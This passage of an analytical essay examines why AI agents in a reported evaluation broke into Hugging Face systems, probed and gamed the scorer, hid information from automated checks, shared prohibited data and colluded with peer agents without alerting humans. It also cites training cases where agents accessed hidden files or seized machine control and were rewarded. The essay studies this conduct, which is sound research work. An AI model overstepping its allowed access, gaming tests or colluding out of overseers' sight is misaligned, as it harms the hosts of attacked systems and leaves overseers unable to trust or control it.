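The agents also seemed less inclined to keep themselves running than the simple robot example would suggest. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others would learn something. Several of these volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. An agent with nothing left to gain has no instrumental reason to continue, so their willingness to stop fits the theory. However, the theory doesn't explain why they would help the others.

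### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying very hard to do what OpenAI had asked. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face says that the agent was mapping out what it could do, not trying to break things, and that it behaved somewhat cautiously. A reader commenting on METR investigator Ajeya Cotra's essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggests that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may simply have been useful ways to finish the task.

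OpenAI's figures support this explanation. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

But under the instructions, only the specified flaw counted, and the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents were pursuing a passing score, which is not quite the same as the task. Within hours they found a way to produce the expected answers, but they kept going because they wrongly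 believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

OpenAI's report says that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the attack was a means of getting a better score.

A second explanation is that training had rewarded this sort of behaviour. OpenAI found examples in its training records. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but got access to the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to set the time on a social media post, although the site had no way to do this. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. The rate of unauthorised probing rose over one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more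 serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, increased sharply.

OpenAI also suggests that the cooperation came from training. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and the habit may have carried over to agents working on separate tasks without such a tool. This would explain why agents helped each other to their own detriment, which the pursuit of a score does not account for well.

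These records are good evidence that training encouraged the behaviour, but they don't isolate the cause. A model that becomes more capable during training can find more ways around its limits, even if earlier successes haven't made it more inclined to look for them. OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the flawed rewards to separate the two effects. METR did not investigate the training, but according to The Decoder, it has called for investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs.

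The third explanation is that the model had a goal, such as gaining access or serving a community of agents, that it would have pursued whatever the task. The agents' loyalty to their "peers" is the best evidence for this. Agents whose runs were ending passed on what they had learned. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

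Other evidence points away from a standing goal. Almost all of the agents' attempts at concealment targeted the scorer and other automated checks, and METR found only rare, weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. In OpenAI's later tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A standing goal should be harder to remove by changing a prompt, although a system might also behave well because it expects closer supervision. METR could not rule out stronger deception. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and found that this model often adopted the agents' point of view.

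The reports best support a combination of the first two explanations. The agents were trying to pass an assigned test, and training had made them more likely to go outside their limits when the permitted route failed. Neither report establishes that the agents had a standing goal, but METR's investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

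To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give the same model a task that it can finish by permitted means, in a sealed copy of the environment with the same openings. If the model pursues only the score, it should usually leave the openings alone. If it has a habit of probing, it may try them anyway and then stop, as some models trained to cheat on coding tests did in unfamiliar tasks. A standing goal would also have to show up in unrelated tasks.
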